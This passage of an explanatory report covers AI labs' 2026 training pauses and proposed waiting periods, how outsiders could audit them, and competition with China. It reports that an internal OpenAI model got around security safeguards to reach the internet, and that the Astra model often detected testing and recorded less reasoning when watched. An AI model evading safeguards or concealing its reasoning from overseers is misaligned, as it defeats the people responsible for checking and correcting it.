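Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic postponed one large training run without stopping its research. Staff can keep improving their methods in smaller experiments and use what they learn in the run that starts in January. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect, but still considers the 14-day wait more important if Anthropic continues it, since it would apply to each new model.

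Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it. This may not contradict Lifland, because the next model could arrive several weeks late while the capabilities that worry people arrive only days late. Amodei also said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic's computers are now much harder to break into, the delay was useful even if it hardly slowed AI progress.

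### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI went further in September and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. An internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Unlike Anthropic's waiting period, the pause was a response to a particular failure, and OpenAI could resume once it had dealt with that failure.

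*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes an earlier pause, when OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking and stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. This was probably the two-week pause in some reinforcement learning that Axios reported in August. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't judge the model's safety, and OpenAI released it anyway.

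OpenAI was stricter with the next version. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so customers probably waited only a few weeks longer for a new model. Halting a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model to develop the next one.

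### Can outsiders check a pause?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin. The newsletter accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is reasonable evidence of a delay, but not of its exact length or of what the company did during it.

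The 14-day rule is even harder to check from outside. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei names nobody to verify the wait, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei generally answers such doubts with embedded evaluators. METR's team at Anthropic would be an obvious choice.

Evaluators would need good records as well as access. In the supplements to the proposal for computing caps, Dean and Larsen describe a database in which a company logs every computing job, including who ran it, which model and data it used, and how much computing time it took. Independent auditors would verify the totals. Dean and Larsen think that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. An auditor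 could search this log for capabilities research that used a new model within 14 days of its training. The auditor would also need a rule about snapshots saved during training, or researchers could use a nearly finished version before the waiting period began.

The log would not settle what counts as safety work. A researcher might use the new model to find mislabelled examples in training data. Removing them may make the next model more honest, but may also make it better at coding. The AI Futures Project expects most research to have both kinds of effect, and companies will understand their own projects better than an auditor does. A company that wanted to get around the wait could describe much useful work as safety research.

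One remedy is to drop the exemption. The AI Futures Project would accept this if the exemption became too complicated or too easy to exploit. But then the people testing and monitoring a new model could not use that model to help them, and safety research would fall behind. The group also suggests requiring companies to publish their safety work, including most of the code. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for it and share the results with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose. But researchers might avoid testing the company's most advanced methods for fear of giving them away. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with about 5% of a company's computing power and allowing exceptions for details such as a model's architecture.

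### Rivals and China

A company that waits alone may lose ground. Rodriguez argues that every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers with a better model, so nobody wants to slow down first. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competitive pressure helps explain why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. Häggström finds the difference indefensible, arguing that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

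Amodei says only a law can make all the companies comply. OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies don't suffer for taking longer over safety. Sam Altman has said he agrees with Amodei about the need to pace frontier development. That makes an agreement more likely, but Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination between companies would need the government's support for legal reasons. Tech Trenches notes that the proposed speed limit has no bill or sponsor yet.

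American law would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six or seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American advances. The estimate is based on computing power. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation seems to cut that in half. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

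Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would set the United States back about four months. Even if China did not slow down at all, the United States would stay ahead, but it would lose more than half of its current lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) also argues that the country has room to slow down. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing at nine to one and expects computing to matter more as AI does more of the research. That advantage could shrink if export controls on chips failed.

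The effect of a waiting period also depends on whether the company sells the model to the public in the meantime. If it does, Chinese companies can begin distilling the model immediately, which is why ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it. But the AI Futures Project sees a benefit in releasing a model before using it for research, because the public then learns what it can do before it has helped build something stronger. Legislators would have to choose between these benefits, and the choice probably depends on how well companies can block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds.

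The risk of theft weakens the case for racing, because an American company that hurries gains very little lead if Chinese spies can steal its model's weights soon after training. The AI Futures Project therefore argues that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when the most dangerous models arrive. The six weeks that Anthropic spent partly on protecting its weights fit this argument well.

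Other critics consider all these waits far too short. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an agreement with China. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume research slowly if the talks fail. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause or a ban as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states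 might build such systems first and AI could bring great benefits.
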